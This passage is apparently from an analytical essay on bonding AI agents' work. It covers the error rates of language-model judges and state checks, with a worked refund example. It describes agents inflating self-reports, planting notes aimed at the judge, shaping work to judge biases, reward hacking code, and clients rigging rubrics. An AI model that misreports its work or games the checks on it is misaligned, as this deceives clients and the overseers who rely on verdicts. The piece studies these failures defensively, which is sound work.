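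Sun and colleagues compared this system with a judge that only reads, using the same underlying model for both. Each judge had to pick a good run out of five attempts at a command-line task. In the 36 tasks where the attempts included both passes and failures, the reading judge picked a passing run 24 times, and the judge that ran checks did so 30 times. The comparison may slightly overstate the second judge's accuracy. Its verdicts fall into a few broad grades, so runs can tie for first place, and a tie counted as correct if any of the tied runs had passed. Picking the best of five is also easier than deciding whether one run is good enough, so the result doesn't provide an α or a β.

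The reading judge's scores show why the second task is harder. The judge scored runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and 139 of its 180 scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. Such scores can still rank the runs of one task, but if a contract set its threshold at 0.5, a difference of a few hundredths could decide who keeps the money.

Running checks introduces its own mistakes. The second judge got six tasks wrong. In two, it rejected the only passing run because it read one clause too literally. In another two, it approved a failing run because its checks relied on files that the agent had left behind. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. A bond contract needs a rule for this case, since returning the bond after every "unverified" verdict would reward agents whose work is hard to check.

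One of its rejections would make a difficult dispute. An agent had written fast code for finding eigenvalues, a standard calculation on tables of numbers, and the code passed the benchmark's official tests. The judge checked 4,083 inputs and found one, with entries around 10²³, for which the answer broke a condition in the task description. Sun and colleagues call the code reward hacking, meaning that it satisfied the test but not the task. The agent delivered the code even though its own stress test had shown a similar failure, which supports their reading. But most clients would never use numbers that large, and a judge that searches long enough may find a literal violation in a lot of honest work.

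The same system can help an operator before it hands in the job. When Sun and colleagues let an agent consult the judge while working, it completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, compared with 63 without the judge, so its failure rate fell from 28% to 16%. The extra checking made each job take about ten times as long. If an honest refund agent failed at these rates, and the shop's verifier had an α of 5% and a β of 20%, no bond would work at the 28% failure rate, but a bond between about $72 and $88 would work at 16%.

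Some criteria don't need a judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracks eleven kinds of misbehaviour by agents that write software. Programs measure seven of them, mostly by comparing files before and after the job to see, for example, whether the agent deleted something it shouldn't have. A judge reads the logs to assess the other four, which include failing to complete the task and wasting computing resources. One of the judge's criteria is whether the agent read the right files. An agent fails it by reading too few of the files on a list or by needlessly opening others. That may be reasonable in a benchmark, but in a bond contract it could punish an operator whose agent opened an extra file to be careful.

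### Why the same file can get two verdicts

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "success" a probability of 60% and "failure" 40%, two runs on the same file will often disagree.

The software can instead always pick the most probable token, but this doesn't remove all the variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ. An unannounced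 update to the model can also change the verdict.

Engineers can remove most of the variation in a model judge's answers. A contract can specify an exact model version, and the parties can save the prompt and the evidence. If the software then always does the arithmetic in the same order, on a specified type of hardware, the model gives the same answer each time. EigenAI's byte-by-byte comparison needs this reproducibility. Cryptographers have also developed proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. A losing operator could check such a proof without repeating the whole computation.

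These measures stop someone from substituting another model or rerunning the judge until it gives the answer they want. If a judge misses 20% of failures and each run is independent, an operator that can request three runs and submit the best one gets a pass for bad work 49% of the time. A client that could do the same would raise an α of 5% to 14%. A bond contract that uses ERC-8004's validation registry has to guard against this because the registry lets validators answer more than once.

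A reproducible verdict can still be wrong. Mishra and colleagues ran their judge repeatedly on 50 conversations, and more than 90% of its labels stayed the same, but it agreed with people on only 39.6% of decisions. A valid proof that this model had run on this prompt would not have shown that its verdict was right.

A majority vote over several runs has the same limitation. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its errors vary at random between runs, a vote of three reduces the error rate to about 10%. But a judge that misunderstands the rule will probably make the same mistake in all three runs.

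### A judge that flagged too much

The comparison with people in *PROBE* covered 208 decisions about the four rules, drawn from 85 conversations. Two of the paper's authors labelled each decision separately and disagreed on one. On the other 207, the results were:

| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 159 decisions, and 121 of those flags were wrong. If each flag had cost an operator its bond, 76% of the forfeitures would have been wrongful. The humans found no violation in 165 decisions, and the judge flagged 121 of them, so its false positive rate (α) was 73%. The humans found a violation in 42 decisions, and the judge missed 4 of them, so its false negative rate (β) was about 10%.

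With these rates, the refund job would need a bond of about $263 to deter cheating, but an honest operator would accept no more than about $20. The share of wrongful forfeitures would also be higher in ordinary use, because violations would be rarer than in this sample, where they made up about a fifth of the decisions. If agents complied 95% of the time, about 94% of the judge's flags would be wrong.

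The share of flags that were right varied widely by rule. It was 65% for a rule that the agent should mention premium options when they were available, and zero for a rule that the agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before booking, holding, changing or cancelling anything. The agent hardly ever did any of those things in the tests, so most conversations had nothing to confirm, but the judge apparently treated a missing confirmation as a violation. A refund judge could make the same mistake with a rule that the agent must ask the shop before refunding more than $50, and fail an agent for refunding $40 without asking.

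Mishra and colleagues also used the judge's flags to train their simulated customer, rewarding it for finding violations. With one training method, flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a simple program that looked for unconfirmed actions found none. The simulated customer had apparently learned to start conversations that confused the judge. A client who receives the forfeited bond would have a financial reason to learn to confuse the judge too.

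The study doesn't name the model it used as the judge, and the people who labelled the decisions were not independent of the project. It also tested only one prompt on four rules in a simulated booking system, so 73% isn't an estimate of α for judges in general. The result is a good reason to measure α separately for each rule before any money depends on that rule.

### A judge whose warnings went nowhere

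Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found errors in the opposite direction in *Catching One in Five*. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, using automatically generated conversations of five to nine customer turns. An automatic check passed or failed each conversation, and a language model judge scored it for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. People then read the full transcripts.

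In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, but the check had not marked any of the conversations as failed.

The judge had commented on many of these problems, so inattention alone doesn't explain the results. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Zhang and colleagues sorted these notes by keyword and found 114 that described trouble with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. The judge had no category for such problems, and it put 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The scores didn't affect whether a conversation passed, because the automatic check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond, or broke a fixed rule in the code.

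An operator whose bond depended on the automatic check could have mishandled orders all day without losing any money. A better model wouldn't have changed that. Before anyone posts money, the parties should test the whole system on work they know is bad and see whether it judges that work a failure.

Acting on every note would have been a poor alternative. It would have failed 57% of conversations, and a client would need to know how many of those notes were wrong before taking any bonds.

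Zhang and colleagues report that their judging system did best on mistakes within a single reply, such as a made-up statistic or an answer in the wrong language, and worst on mistakes that depend on several turns. In one test, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To see the danger, the judge has to connect the allergy to drinks the customer chose earlier. A judge that sees only the refund agent's final letter could also miss that the customer had asked for a replacement instead of a refund.

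### A redesign that fixed one error rate

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier against two earlier judges of web agents. WebVoyager's judge reads screenshots and the agent's final answer, and WebJudge reads selected screenshots and the list of actions. Their own experts labelled 140 runs by a small web agent, and outside reviewers labelled another 106 runs on different tasks. The table gives each judge's error rates on outcomes. The last two columns apply these rates to the refund job, with the same fee and costs as before.

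| Judge and model | Runs | α | β | Smallest bond that deters cheating | Largest bond an honest operator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 140 | 24% | 45% | $145 | $62 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 140 | 33% | 22% | $100 | $45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 140 | 32% | 1% | $67 | $47 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 106 | 12% | 60% | $161 | $125 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 106 | 12% | 40% | $94 | $125 |
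| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 106 | 31% | 8% | $74 | $48 |

The redesign nearly eliminated missed failures, but the Universal Verifier still marked almost a third of the runs that people considered successful as failures. With a $20 fee, no bond would work for the refund job at either pair of the verifier's error rates. The shop would have to pay about $26.50 before an honest operator would accept the $67 bond. If 95% of jobs met the obligation, an α of 32% would make about 86% of forfeitures wrongful.

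The only row in the table that allows a workable bond is for WebJudge, which agreed with people much less often overall. This is weak evidence in WebJudge's favour, because the published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs were successes, so the difference between an α of 12% and one of 31% is about three runs. On the other set, where roughly 80 runs were successes, WebJudge had an α of 33%. Still, the comparison shows that the judge with the best overall accuracy may be the wrong one for a bond.

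Rosset and colleagues had good reason to care more about β, because they wanted a judge for training and testing agents, where false successes corrupt the results. When they let an AI research agent try to improve the judge, they told it to raise agreement with humans and automatically undid any change that made the judge count more failures as successes. Someone building a judge for bonds could likewise undo any change that raises α.

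Using a newer model didn't solve the problem by itself. When Rosset and colleagues ran the WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2, β on the 140 runs fell from 45% to 10%, but α rose from 24% to 44%, because the newer model was stricter with good work as well as bad. More capable models have come out since and may well do better, but an operator shouldn't assume that upgrading the judge will help.

The estimate of α also depends on whose labels we treat as correct. The outside reviewers first labelled each run without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. By those labels, the judge had marked 62% of the successful runs as failures. The reviewers then read its reasoning and changed about one outcome label in six, nearly all from success to failure, which lowered the figure to 35%. Rosset and colleagues think the judge had found failures that the reviewers had missed. That is probably true in many cases,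 but a confident written explanation can also persuade reviewers to change correct labels.

### What high agreement leaves out

Some tests report much better results. In a June 2026 test, a judge that had reference answers matched humans on 48 of 50 cases, but α and β can't be calculated from that 96% agreement alone. If five of the 50 cases were failures and the judge missed two of them, β would be 40%. Agreement can also be high when a judge catches no failures. If 95% of an agent's jobs succeed, a judge that passes every job is right 95% of the time, even though it never makes the agent forfeit a bond.

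Researchers often report Cohen's κ for this reason. It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *PROBE*, κ was 0.08 between the judge and people, compared with 0.985 between people. But κ also combines both kinds of error into one number, so it can't be used to set the size of a bond.

A judge's agreement with people can also drop on new work. The WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks in its original validation. In the tests by Rosset and colleagues, it was right on 67% of one set of runs and 48% of the other. The agents, tasks and instructions to reviewers differed between the two studies, and they would also differ for a shop that adopted a judge because of its published accuracy.

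Results for single criteria can also mislead, because an operator loses its bond if the judge finds a failure on any criterion. Each additional criterion is therefore another chance for a wrongful forfeiture. iPrefBench reports 95.7% agreement on single criteria. Suppose the judge is wrong 4.3% of the time whether or not a criterion is met, its errors are independent, and the job has five criteria. A perfect job then passes all five only 80% of the time (0.957⁵), so α for the whole job is about 20%.

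β moves the other way. If the agent broke one criterion, it passes only if the judge misses that failure and makes no false accusation on the other four, which happens about 3.6% of the time. Some bad work therefore fails for the wrong reason. For the refund job, a judge with 4.3% for both rates would allow a bond between $49 and $349. With five criteria, the range shrinks to between $59 and $76. With ten, α reaches 36% and no bond works.

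Real errors are seldom independent. A judge that misreads the order may get several criteria wrong at once, in which case α for the job grows more slowly than in this example. Finding the actual error rates requires measuring them on whole jobs. A contract can limit the harm from errors by listing fewer criteria, or by requiring a second review before a single failed criterion costs the operator money.

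### Limiting false alarms in advance

If α is the obstacle to a workable bond, a designer might want to hold it at a chosen level. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this for any judge that scores a trajectory step by step. The method leaves the judge unchanged and works out how suspicious a sequence of scores must be to count as a failure.

The method needs a set of past trajectories with known outcomes. It uses part of this set to train a simple statistical model that estimates M, the probability of a sequence of scores in a failed job divided by its probability in a successful one. For each successful trajectory in the rest of the set, the method records the highest value M reached at any step. It then chooses a threshold that few successful jobs would cross. On a new job, it raises an alarm as soon as M goes above the threshold.

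Using the highest value matters because the method tests the job after every step, and a small chance of a false alarm at each step adds up, as it does over many verified jobs. The threshold limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole job, however long it lasts.

For this guarantee, the designer chooses a maximum false alarm rate and a probability, δ, that the actual rate exceeds it because the past trajectories were an unlucky sample. If the shop wants α to be at most 5% and sets δ at 5%, it needs at least 59 successful trajectories to choose the threshold. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest value of M that any of them reached. This threshold is too low only if all 59 came from the least suspicious 95% of successful jobs. The chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

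An α of at most 1% would require 299 successful trajectories. With fewer than the required number, the method never raises an alarm, so α stays within its limit but β is 100%. The statistical model needs its own examples, including failures. In tests on mathematics and question-answering tasks, Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled trajectories in total were enough for good results.

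Limiting α, the false alarm rate, doesn't limit β. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues asked for an α of at most 40%. Their method flagged 31% of the successful trajectories and caught 78% of the failures. Applying a threshold directly to the judge's scores caught 84% of the failures but flagged 60% of the successes. An α of 31% would be too high for the refund job, where a verifier that catches 78% of failures needs an α below about 20%. The shop could ask for a lower α, but the method would then catch fewer failures. If the judge gives good and bad letters similar scores, no threshold can separate them.

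The bound also depends on the labels being right. The questions in these tests have known answers, but somebody would have to label a few hundred old refund letters as accurate or inaccurate. If that person was too lenient or too strict, the method would reproduce the mistake, and the guarantee would only cover agreement with that person's labels.

The proof assumes that new successful jobs come from the same distribution as the old ones, and agents that adapt can break this assumption. If operators switch to a new model that writes longer explanations, and the judge scores these lower, honest agents could cross the old threshold much more than 5% of the time. An update to the judge would have the same effect. Even if nothing changes, the 5% bound is an average over all successful jobs, so an honest operator with an unusual way of working may cross the threshold far more often than others.

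If cheats learn to produce trajectories that look like good work, the false alarm rate for honest agents doesn't change, but the miss rate β rises. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can reverse the method to bound missed failures instead. That would require a collection of past failures, and an operator that wanted to cheat would have an incentive to find a way of cheating that wasn't in the collection.

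A further mismatch arises if the shop sets the threshold using all its successful jobs but consults the judge only when a customer complains. The good work the judge evaluates will then be an unusual selection, including the odd letters and confusing orders that made people complain, and its α on those jobs could be well above 5%. The shop should instead set the threshold using past disputes in which the agent turned out to be right. It would need at least 59 of them for the 5% bound, which a small shop might take years to collect.

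## What a judged agent can do to a language model judge

The error rates above mostly come from agents that had no bond to lose and weren't trying to influence the judge. When there is a bond, the party with money at risk writes much of what the judge reads. The refund agent writes the letter, the record of its reasoning and the final summary of what it did. The shop's payment records may be the only evidence from another source.

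Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone who works on another's behalf may have different aims and can withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change in markets where agents act for many parties with unknown aims.

The refund agent could mislead the judge in its self-report by claiming a $40 refund that it never made. It could include text meant for the judge in its letter to the customer. Or it could tailor the letter to the judge's known preferences, with a courteous paragraph for every criterion and a wrong explanation of why the customer got only $40.

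### Misleading self-reports

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured the effect of the self-report alone. The researchers collected 800 trajectories of agents using websites and had a language model rewrite the agents' stated reasoning. They left the actions and screenshots unchanged, so any change in the verdict came from the rewritten words. In one case, an agent booking a hotel package clicked 31 March instead of 30 March. The judge correctly ruled the attempt a failure, but ruled it a success when the rewritten reasoning claimed the agent had chosen the right date.

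The study tested nine judges. Inventing progress was the most effective kind of rewriting on average. It raised the missed failure rate (β) by 20 to 30 percentage points for two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A more confident tone, with no new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. For three judges, the published increases are enough to calculate β before and after rewriting. The last two columns assume α is 5%.

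| Judge | β, original reasoning | β, rewritten reasoning | Smallest bond, original | Smallest bond, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 56% | $68 | $117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 23% | $57 | $63 |
| o4-mini | 6% | 14% | $51 | $55 |

An honest operator would accept a bond of up to $300 at that α, so a bond could still work with any of these judges. But with GPT-4o as the judge, the original $100 bond would no longer deter cheating. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. A judge's accuracy on the original reasoning poorly predicted how well it resisted the rewritten version.

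Misleading a judge in this way takes almost no effort. The researchers also ran two live agents that succeeded about equally often on 50 tasks. They told one to describe problems frankly and the other to write confidently and play problems down. Two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

### Text addressed to the judge

Recent large models resist simple versions of this attack well. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and added a note vouching for the wrong one. The instructions told every judge to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 2.3% of the correct verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5 and of GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, it reversed 1.1% for GPT-5.6 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

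Smaller models were much less reliable. The note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts from a general model with four billion parameters. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing text and can be much cheaper to run. Five resisted about as well as the large models, but the other nine had between 16.7% and 49% of their correct verdicts reversed. A shop that wants to save money on verification could easily choose one of the nine.

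Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present, so the note seems to have counted against the answer that contained it. That lowers β but could raise α, because honest agents also write that they have checked their work. Subramanian added notes only to wrong answers, so the test doesn't measure how often a note would count against a correct one.

The test used three fixed texts, but an operator with money at stake can keep trying new ones. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of working, 100 attempts would give the operator about a 33% chance of at least one success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, reports that the best strings researchers found by deliberate search made older judges accept more than 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper bound. More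 realistic additions worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges based on Llama models, and at most 23% of the time on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

### Work shaped to the judge's preferences

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias is whatever the judge rewards that isn't quality, such as length or flattery. An operator can reach the pass mark by raising either quality or bias, and bias may be cheaper.

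In the extreme case, a judge accepts an answer that is little more than a symbol or a stock phrase. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges did this when comparing an answer with a known correct one. According to *Checking the Checkers*, o1 accepted such answers 6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. All of these models are now old, and a simple check for missing content would stop the crudest cases.

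An agent trained against a judge can learn tricks that are harder to catch. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to score well with a judge that had itself learned from a larger model. The small model learned to avoid the task in a way that judges scored highly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though it had never trained against GPT-4.1. The full training took eight servers about five days, which is far too expensive for one $40 refund but might be profitable over many thousands of them.

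Shaping can also make the work worse while it appears to improve on every listed criterion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a list of criteria for medical consultations raised the answers' coverage by five points and lowered their appropriateness by 28. A refund letter could likewise mention the amount, the damage, the policy and the shipping charge, and still mislead the customer about what the shop owes.

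All of this can happen without the operator intending it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that models trained on a judge's scores began adding claims that they were correct, which the judge could reward. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that raised their scores by adopting the judge's phrasing without improving the work. A contract that punishes only deliberate manipulation would therefore miss much of the problem.

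The same biases can also hurt honest agents. In Subramanian's tests, fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes text, including Opus 5.5. Rewriting the better of two answers in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of these judges' verdicts. An accurate refund letter might therefore fail because it sounds too upset about the broken item.

### What the client can do

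The client often drafts the obligation and holds the business records, so it can influence the judge too. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, searched for natural-looking edits to a judge's criteria that would produce wrong verdicts on a chosen kind of case. They kept only edits that did at least as well as the original criteria on a separate validation set. The edited criteria reduced accuracy on the chosen cases by up to 9.5% for helpfulness judgements and 27.9% for harmlessness judgements.

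Suppose the shop adds the criterion "the letter resolves the customer's complaint". The verdicts are sensible when the parties test it on past full refunds. On a partial refund, though, a correct letter can fail because the customer is still unhappy. A client who receives the forfeited bond has a reason to look for criteria like this. Ding and colleagues measured which of two answers a judge preferred, so their figures are not estimates of α.

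Who writes the judge's standing instructions matters even more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks through these instructions were considerably more effective than attacks through the content under review. Neither party should be able to change the instructions after the operator posts the bond.

The shop can also choose what to submit. If it changed its returns policy after the job and sends the judge the new version, an accurate letter will look inaccurate, and using a better model wouldn't reveal the older policy. The parties can prevent this by saving a copy of the policy before work starts. They can't do the same for evidence that appears later, such as a phone call in which the shop told the agent to leave out the shipping charge.

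### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to warn the judge not to trust the agent's account. In *Gaming the Judge*, invented progress raised β for GPT-4o by 27 points without a warning and by 18 points with one. For o4-mini, the warning reduced the increase from 7.5 points to 3. Warnings also made judges stricter with good work.

Withholding the agent's self-report from the judge stops the agent from using it to lie, but also makes the agent's actions harder to interpret. When the researchers removed the original, unmanipulated reasoning, the share of real successes that o4-mini recognised fell by about 13 points, so α rose by the same amount. If α was 5% before, it is now 18%, and an honest operator accepts a bond of at most $83 instead of $300. For this judge and this job, withholding the report does more harm than the manipulation it is meant to prevent. Even if withholding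 it returned β to its original 6%, bonds would work only between about $60 and $83, compared with $55 to $300 when the report is included and manipulated.

A contract can instead let the judge see the self-report but require outside evidence for every important claim. The payment processor's record would have to confirm the refund, and the mail provider's copy would show what the customer received. A false claim about the refund would then be useless, but the judge must still read the letter and could be influenced by it. An honest operator also bears the risk that a third party kept no record. *OPD Before RL* describes a milder rule that requires the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion. Suspicious answers received lower scores when they were rescored under this rule, but a quotation from the agent's own letter can't prove that a refund took place.

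Fixing the criteria before work starts prevents the client from adding new ones afterwards. Badiss presents this as the main protection against bad-faith disputes in *Integrating Verdikta Into Your AI Agent Stack*, a promotional guide to a service that judges agents' work. But the operator then knows exactly what to optimise for. A judge may also follow the criteria less closely than the parties expect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers, which should have reversed every verdict. The judge changed its verdict on only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another.

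In the service that Badiss describes, several models commit to their verdicts before any can see the others'. Badiss claims this prevents operators from tailoring work to a known judge, but sealed votes only prevent the models from copying each other. To prevent tailoring, the service would also have to keep the operator from learning which models will vote, for example by drawing them at random after the agent submits the work.

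Suppose an operator has a trick that raises β from 20% to 70% for one judge in a pool of five and doesn't affect the others. If the contract always uses that judge, the smallest bond that deters cheating is $180, ignoring the cost of the trick. If it draws one of the five at random, β averages 30% and the smallest bond is $69. Drawing at random doesn't help if the trick works on all five, and Liu and colleagues showed that a trick can carry over to new judges. Keeping the judge secret also puts honest operators at a disadvantage, because they can't check before posting a bond how often the judge fails good work.

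The criteria can also be chosen at random. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a training method that leaves out some criteria at every step, so that a model never optimises for the same list twice. In a bond contract that ignored one of five criteria at random, an agent that broke a single criterion would go unpunished at least 20% of the time. It might be better to rescore randomly chosen jobs with another judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares scores from the judge used in training with those from a stronger judge of a different model family. If the first judge's scores for an agent rise while the second's fall, the agent has probably learned the first judge's preferences.

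Limits on resubmission prevent an operator from running the official judge until it passes the work, but if the judge is a public model, the operator can still rehearse by running the same model privately. Resubmission also has honest uses. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted a judge while working failed much less often, and a strict limit on consultation would lose that benefit.

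### Why three judges may be little better than one

A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On 400 pairs of answers, the three judges were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error gives no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together.

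If three judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%.

For a simple model of shared errors, suppose that on 56% of cases all three judges behave as one, and on the rest they err independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.56, and the majority is wrong with probability

0.56 × 8% + 0.44 × 1.8% ≈ 5.3%.

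The real panel did worse, with an error rate of 6.7%. The two extra judges corrected about five of 400 verdicts. On a second dataset, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%.

For the refund bond, suppose that α and β both equal the overall error rate. With one judge, the bond can then be between $54 and $188. With three independent judges, it could be between $47 and $825, but at the panel's measured error rate it can only be between $52 and $224.

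Researchers also express correlation as a number of effective votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel of three had 1.41 effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found about 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) got about two effective votes from 32 judges. Choosing different model families helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

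Hossain and colleagues got the most independent information from a panel that mixed leading models with smaller open ones, although its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models. Such a panel would also include the kind of small judge that was easiest to manipulate in Subramanian's tests. An operator could then manipulate the weaker judges and need only a few of the stronger ones to make an ordinary mistake.

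Panels give some protection against tricks that work on only a few models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against panels of three and 26.8% against panels of five. The drop is useful, but a client using five judges would pay for all five and still face a high β′.

### Would a stronger model make a safe judge?

Better models could solve these problems, but only if they judge more accurately, stay accurate under manipulation, and keep pace with the agents they judge.

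Better models usually judge more accurately, but the gap depends on the task. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the three leading models were right 92% of the time on general answers, compared with 66% for five small open models. On the safety dataset, the figures were 71% and 65%.

A judge that is accurate on honest work can still be manipulated. The strongest judges rejected Subramanian's notes almost every time, but fake citations changed about three in ten of their verdicts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting nearly empty answers, and asking judges to reason first didn't reliably help.

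Judges do better when the task makes cheating easy to recognise. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 looked for programs that passed a coding problem's tests without solving the problem. On the unambiguous problems, it wrongly flagged one program and, as far as the researchers knew, missed no cheating. The researchers expected cheating to be harder to detect in larger programs with more complex goals, where others had less success with judges.

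More capable agents can also be harder to judge. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired judges and agents of four sizes from one model family and tested how well the judges detected deception. Ordinary language model judges became less accurate as the agents got larger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that when a system is rated 400 points higher than its overseer on a chess-style scale, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10% of the time in a search for hidden flaws in code. But a judge stronger than the agent isn't necessarily safe, since Liu and colleagues' small model beat much larger judges after enough practice.

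Bond contracts can make it harder for the judge to keep up with the agent. If a contract specifies the judge's exact model version so that verdicts are reproducible, the operator can still upgrade its agent, and can study the judge for as long as the contract lasts. Replacing the judge regularly would help, but the parties would have to measure α again each time, and an operator that had already posted a bond could reasonably object to a new judge.

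## State checks: what they read, what they miss and how they are gamed

A state check ignores the agent's account of its work, so the confident reports and planted notes that mislead a language model judge don't affect it. But because its rules are fixed, it fails every honest agent whose work falls under a wrong rule and passes every cheat that exploits a gap in the rules.

### A check for the $40 refund

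For the refund job, the check could look like this:

```
before = copy of the order, saved when the operator posted the bond
now    = payment_system.get_order(order_id)

if the query failed or fields are missing:       return UNDECIDED

new = refunds in now that are not in before
if any refund in new is still pending:           return UNDECIDED

done = refunds in new with status "completed"
if total(done) is not $40.00:                    return FAILURE
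if any refund in done went to a different card
   from the one that paid for the order:         return FAILURE
if the shipping charge differs from before:      return FAILURE
if anything else in the order has changed:       return FAILURE

return SUCCESS
```

The rule about the card catches the theft in the earlier example, where the agent sends the $40 to an account its operator controls. Without that rule, the check would find a completed refund of the right amount and return success every time. β for this theft would be 100%, and no bond would deter it, even if the check caught every ordinary mistake, such as a refund of $45. An average β from past jobs is therefore a poor guide to how well a state check deters theft, because a cheat can read the code and choose a case it doesn't cover.

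The last rule needs a list of exceptions. A refund changes the order's balance and the time of its last update. A check that treated either as an unwanted change would fail every honest agent.

None of these rules covers the letter. The program could also query the mail system to confirm that a message containing "$40" went to the customer's address. But a letter saying "We have refunded $40, which is all our policy allows" would pass even if the policy allows more. The program could check the full text if the shop approved a fixed letter for each situation and required an exact match, but then the shop would hardly need an agent to write it.

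An operator can run a published check before it hands in the work. This lets an honest operator discover that the refund is still pending, or that it mistyped the amount, in time to act, which a secret model judge would not allow. A dishonest operator can also use the check to test tricks. It might need many attempts to find a trick that fools a model judge some of the time, but a trick that passes a state check once will keep passing until someone changes the code or the data.

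### Why the answer can change

The simplest reason is delay. Suppose 90% of correct refunds complete within a day and 99% within five days. A program that read the order after one day and counted pending refunds as failures would have an α of at least 10%, so an honest operator would accept a bond of at most $150. If the program waited five days, delays would add only one percentage point to α. For an operator that could earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up $100 for the extra four days would cost about 11 cents. It would be better still for the program to return "undecided" while a refund is pending and check again later, since most jobs would then finish early.

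Outages also make the check return "undecided", so the contract has to say what happens to the bond if the query keeps failing. Returning the bond would reward an operator that caused the failure, for instance by having its agent revoke the check's access to the payment system, and taking the bond would reward a shop that revoked the same access. It seems safer to keep the money locked while the program retries the query, and to pass the case to a person after a fixed number of days.

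Other people can change the order too. A shop employee might refund the shipping charge as a goodwill gesture the day after the agent finishes. If the check reads the order on day five, it will fail the agent for the employee's refund. The order's current state doesn't show who made the refund, so the check also needs a log that records the time of each change and the account that made it. The agent needs its own login, because the log can't separate its actions from the staff's if they share one.

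Software updates can also move the data a check reads. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that imported three photographs into a photo program, tagged them and gave them star ratings. Its work passed six of the check's ten criteria and failed the four about tags. The agent had added the tags correctly, but the program now kept tag definitions in a different database file from the one the check queried, so the query returned an error, which the check counted as a failure.

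Under a contract that took the bond in proportion to failed criteria, that agent's operator would have lost 40% of it over one outdated assumption. Treating errors as "undecided" would have prevented this, but it wouldn't help with a change that causes no error. For example, if a payment system begins to report amounts in cents instead of dollars, a correct $40 refund appears as 4,000.

### Whose fault was it?

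If the check works properly and finds no refund, the obligation is unmet, but several different events could have led to the empty record.

| What happened | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
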